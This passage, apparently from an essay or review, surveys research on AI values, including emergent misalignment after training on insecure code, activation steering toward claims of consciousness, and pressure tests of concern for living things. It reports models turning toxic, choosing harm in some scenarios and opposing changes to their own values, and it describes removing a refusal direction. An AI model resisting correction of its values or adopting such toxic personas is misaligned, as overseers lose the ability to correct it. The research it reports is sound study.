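Even if the scores are right, they do not show that the trained models value nature for its own sake. The best option in the main test was good for both people and nature, so a model that cared only about people could have chosen it. The researchers also wrote scenarios in which helping people, nature or AI meant harming another of the three. The two model versions they tested chose harm in about 31 per cent of these scenarios, even without pressure. They have not yet worked out whose interests the models sacrificed.

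### Changing what a model values

Training can also unintentionally weaken a model's regard for people. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models began to give toxic answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect, called *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models.

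Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational, so the flaws alone cannot have been the cause. A plausible explanation is that the model learned something about the sort of person who would slip a security hole into a stranger's program, and then answered other questions as that person might.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the training with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model and two Qwen models. It compared each original model with a version trained on insecure code and a version trained in the same way on secure code. Each version answered each of eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o rated how well the answers aligned with human values. All four models received lower ratings after training on insecure code.

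Here a model lost some of its decency by accident, so a company that trained a model to cut corners in one kind of work might get a model that treats people worse in general. The opposite accident, in which a machine picks up concern for people without anyone intending it, would refute version B.

Researchers can change a model's stated values without training it. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) worked with three small models from Google and Meta. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated text in which a model claims to be conscious from text in which it denies being conscious. They then steered the models along that direction, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotion vectors.

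The steered models claimed to be conscious, and they also attributed more mind to animals. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average rating for animals rose from 4.04 to 7.54, while 500 Americans gave an average of 6.25. The models' answers to 95 survey questions about religion, values, hope and similar subjects moved closer to those of the American public. For example, they became more inclined to say there is life after death.

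Kim and colleagues also removed the internal pattern that makes the models refuse harmful requests. This had similar but smaller effects, raising the figure for animals to 5.59. They conclude that training chatbots not to claim consciousness may have made them underrate the minds of animals, presumably unintentionally. They have not shown that the models' view of their own consciousness causes the other changes.

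The steered models attributed almost as much mind to technology, at 6.82, as to animals, while people gave technology only 1.86. This suggests the models had not become especially perceptive about animals. Believing that animals have minds is also different from caring what happens to them, since a fox hunter may be quite sure that foxes feel fear and still hunt them. The researchers did not test whether the steered models would treat an animal any better.

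The models' scores on tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts did not change significantly. At least in models this small, answers about which creatures have minds can evidently change without a significant change in the ability to work out what someone believes.

### Whether concern grows with capability

In ordinary use, language models mostly behave decently. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analysed 308,210 conversations with Claude from February 2025 that called for some judgement. Claude usually supported what users wanted. It strongly resisted them in 3.0 per cent of conversations, typically when a request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. In those cases it appealed to values such as preventing harm. The values it expressed most often were helpfulness and professionalism, which seem more typical of a good employee than of a great humanitarian.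 The researchers work for Anthropic and used Claude to classify the conversations, although human reviewers agreed with a sample of the results.

More capable models tend to have more similar values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. The advanced models clustered around a narrow, idealised set of values, while smaller open models varied more. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' preferences became more alike as capability increased. The more capable models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, but they were also more opposed to having their own values changed, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity.

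This doesn't necessarily show that intelligence leads to good values. The companies that build the most capable models also train them on much the same text, then put a lot of work into teaching them to behave well. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the shared text makes the models' preferences similar, and Zhang and colleagues point to the later training.

Separating the two causes would require changing a model's values while keeping its capability the same, or the reverse. Northen and Wang came close to the first with four versions of one model that knew about equally much but differed greatly in how often they chose irreversible harm. Kim and colleagues changed what models said about animals without affecting their scores on reasoning tests. Within the limits of these tests, concern and capability can change independently, as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect. But the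 thesis is about what is possible at any level of intelligence, and none of these models is a superintelligence.

Widely used models differ too. Northen and Wang gave 21 of them a version of their pressure test, and the breaking scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.927. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 0.000, while most of the others expressed concern for living things and then gave way under pressure. Claude helped write the scenarios, which may have favoured the Claude models. A score of zero could also mean either that a model is deeply committed or that the test was too weak to break it.

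Language models thus start with fairly humane habits, roughly as Heylighen predicted, but the tests cannot show exactly where these habits come from. Nearly all the models had both learned from human writing and been trained as assistants, and both kinds of training seem to have shaped Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences. In some models the habits are easy to override. Qwen3-30B usually protected living things until someone told it to ignore side effects, an instruction that a manager facing a deadline might well give.
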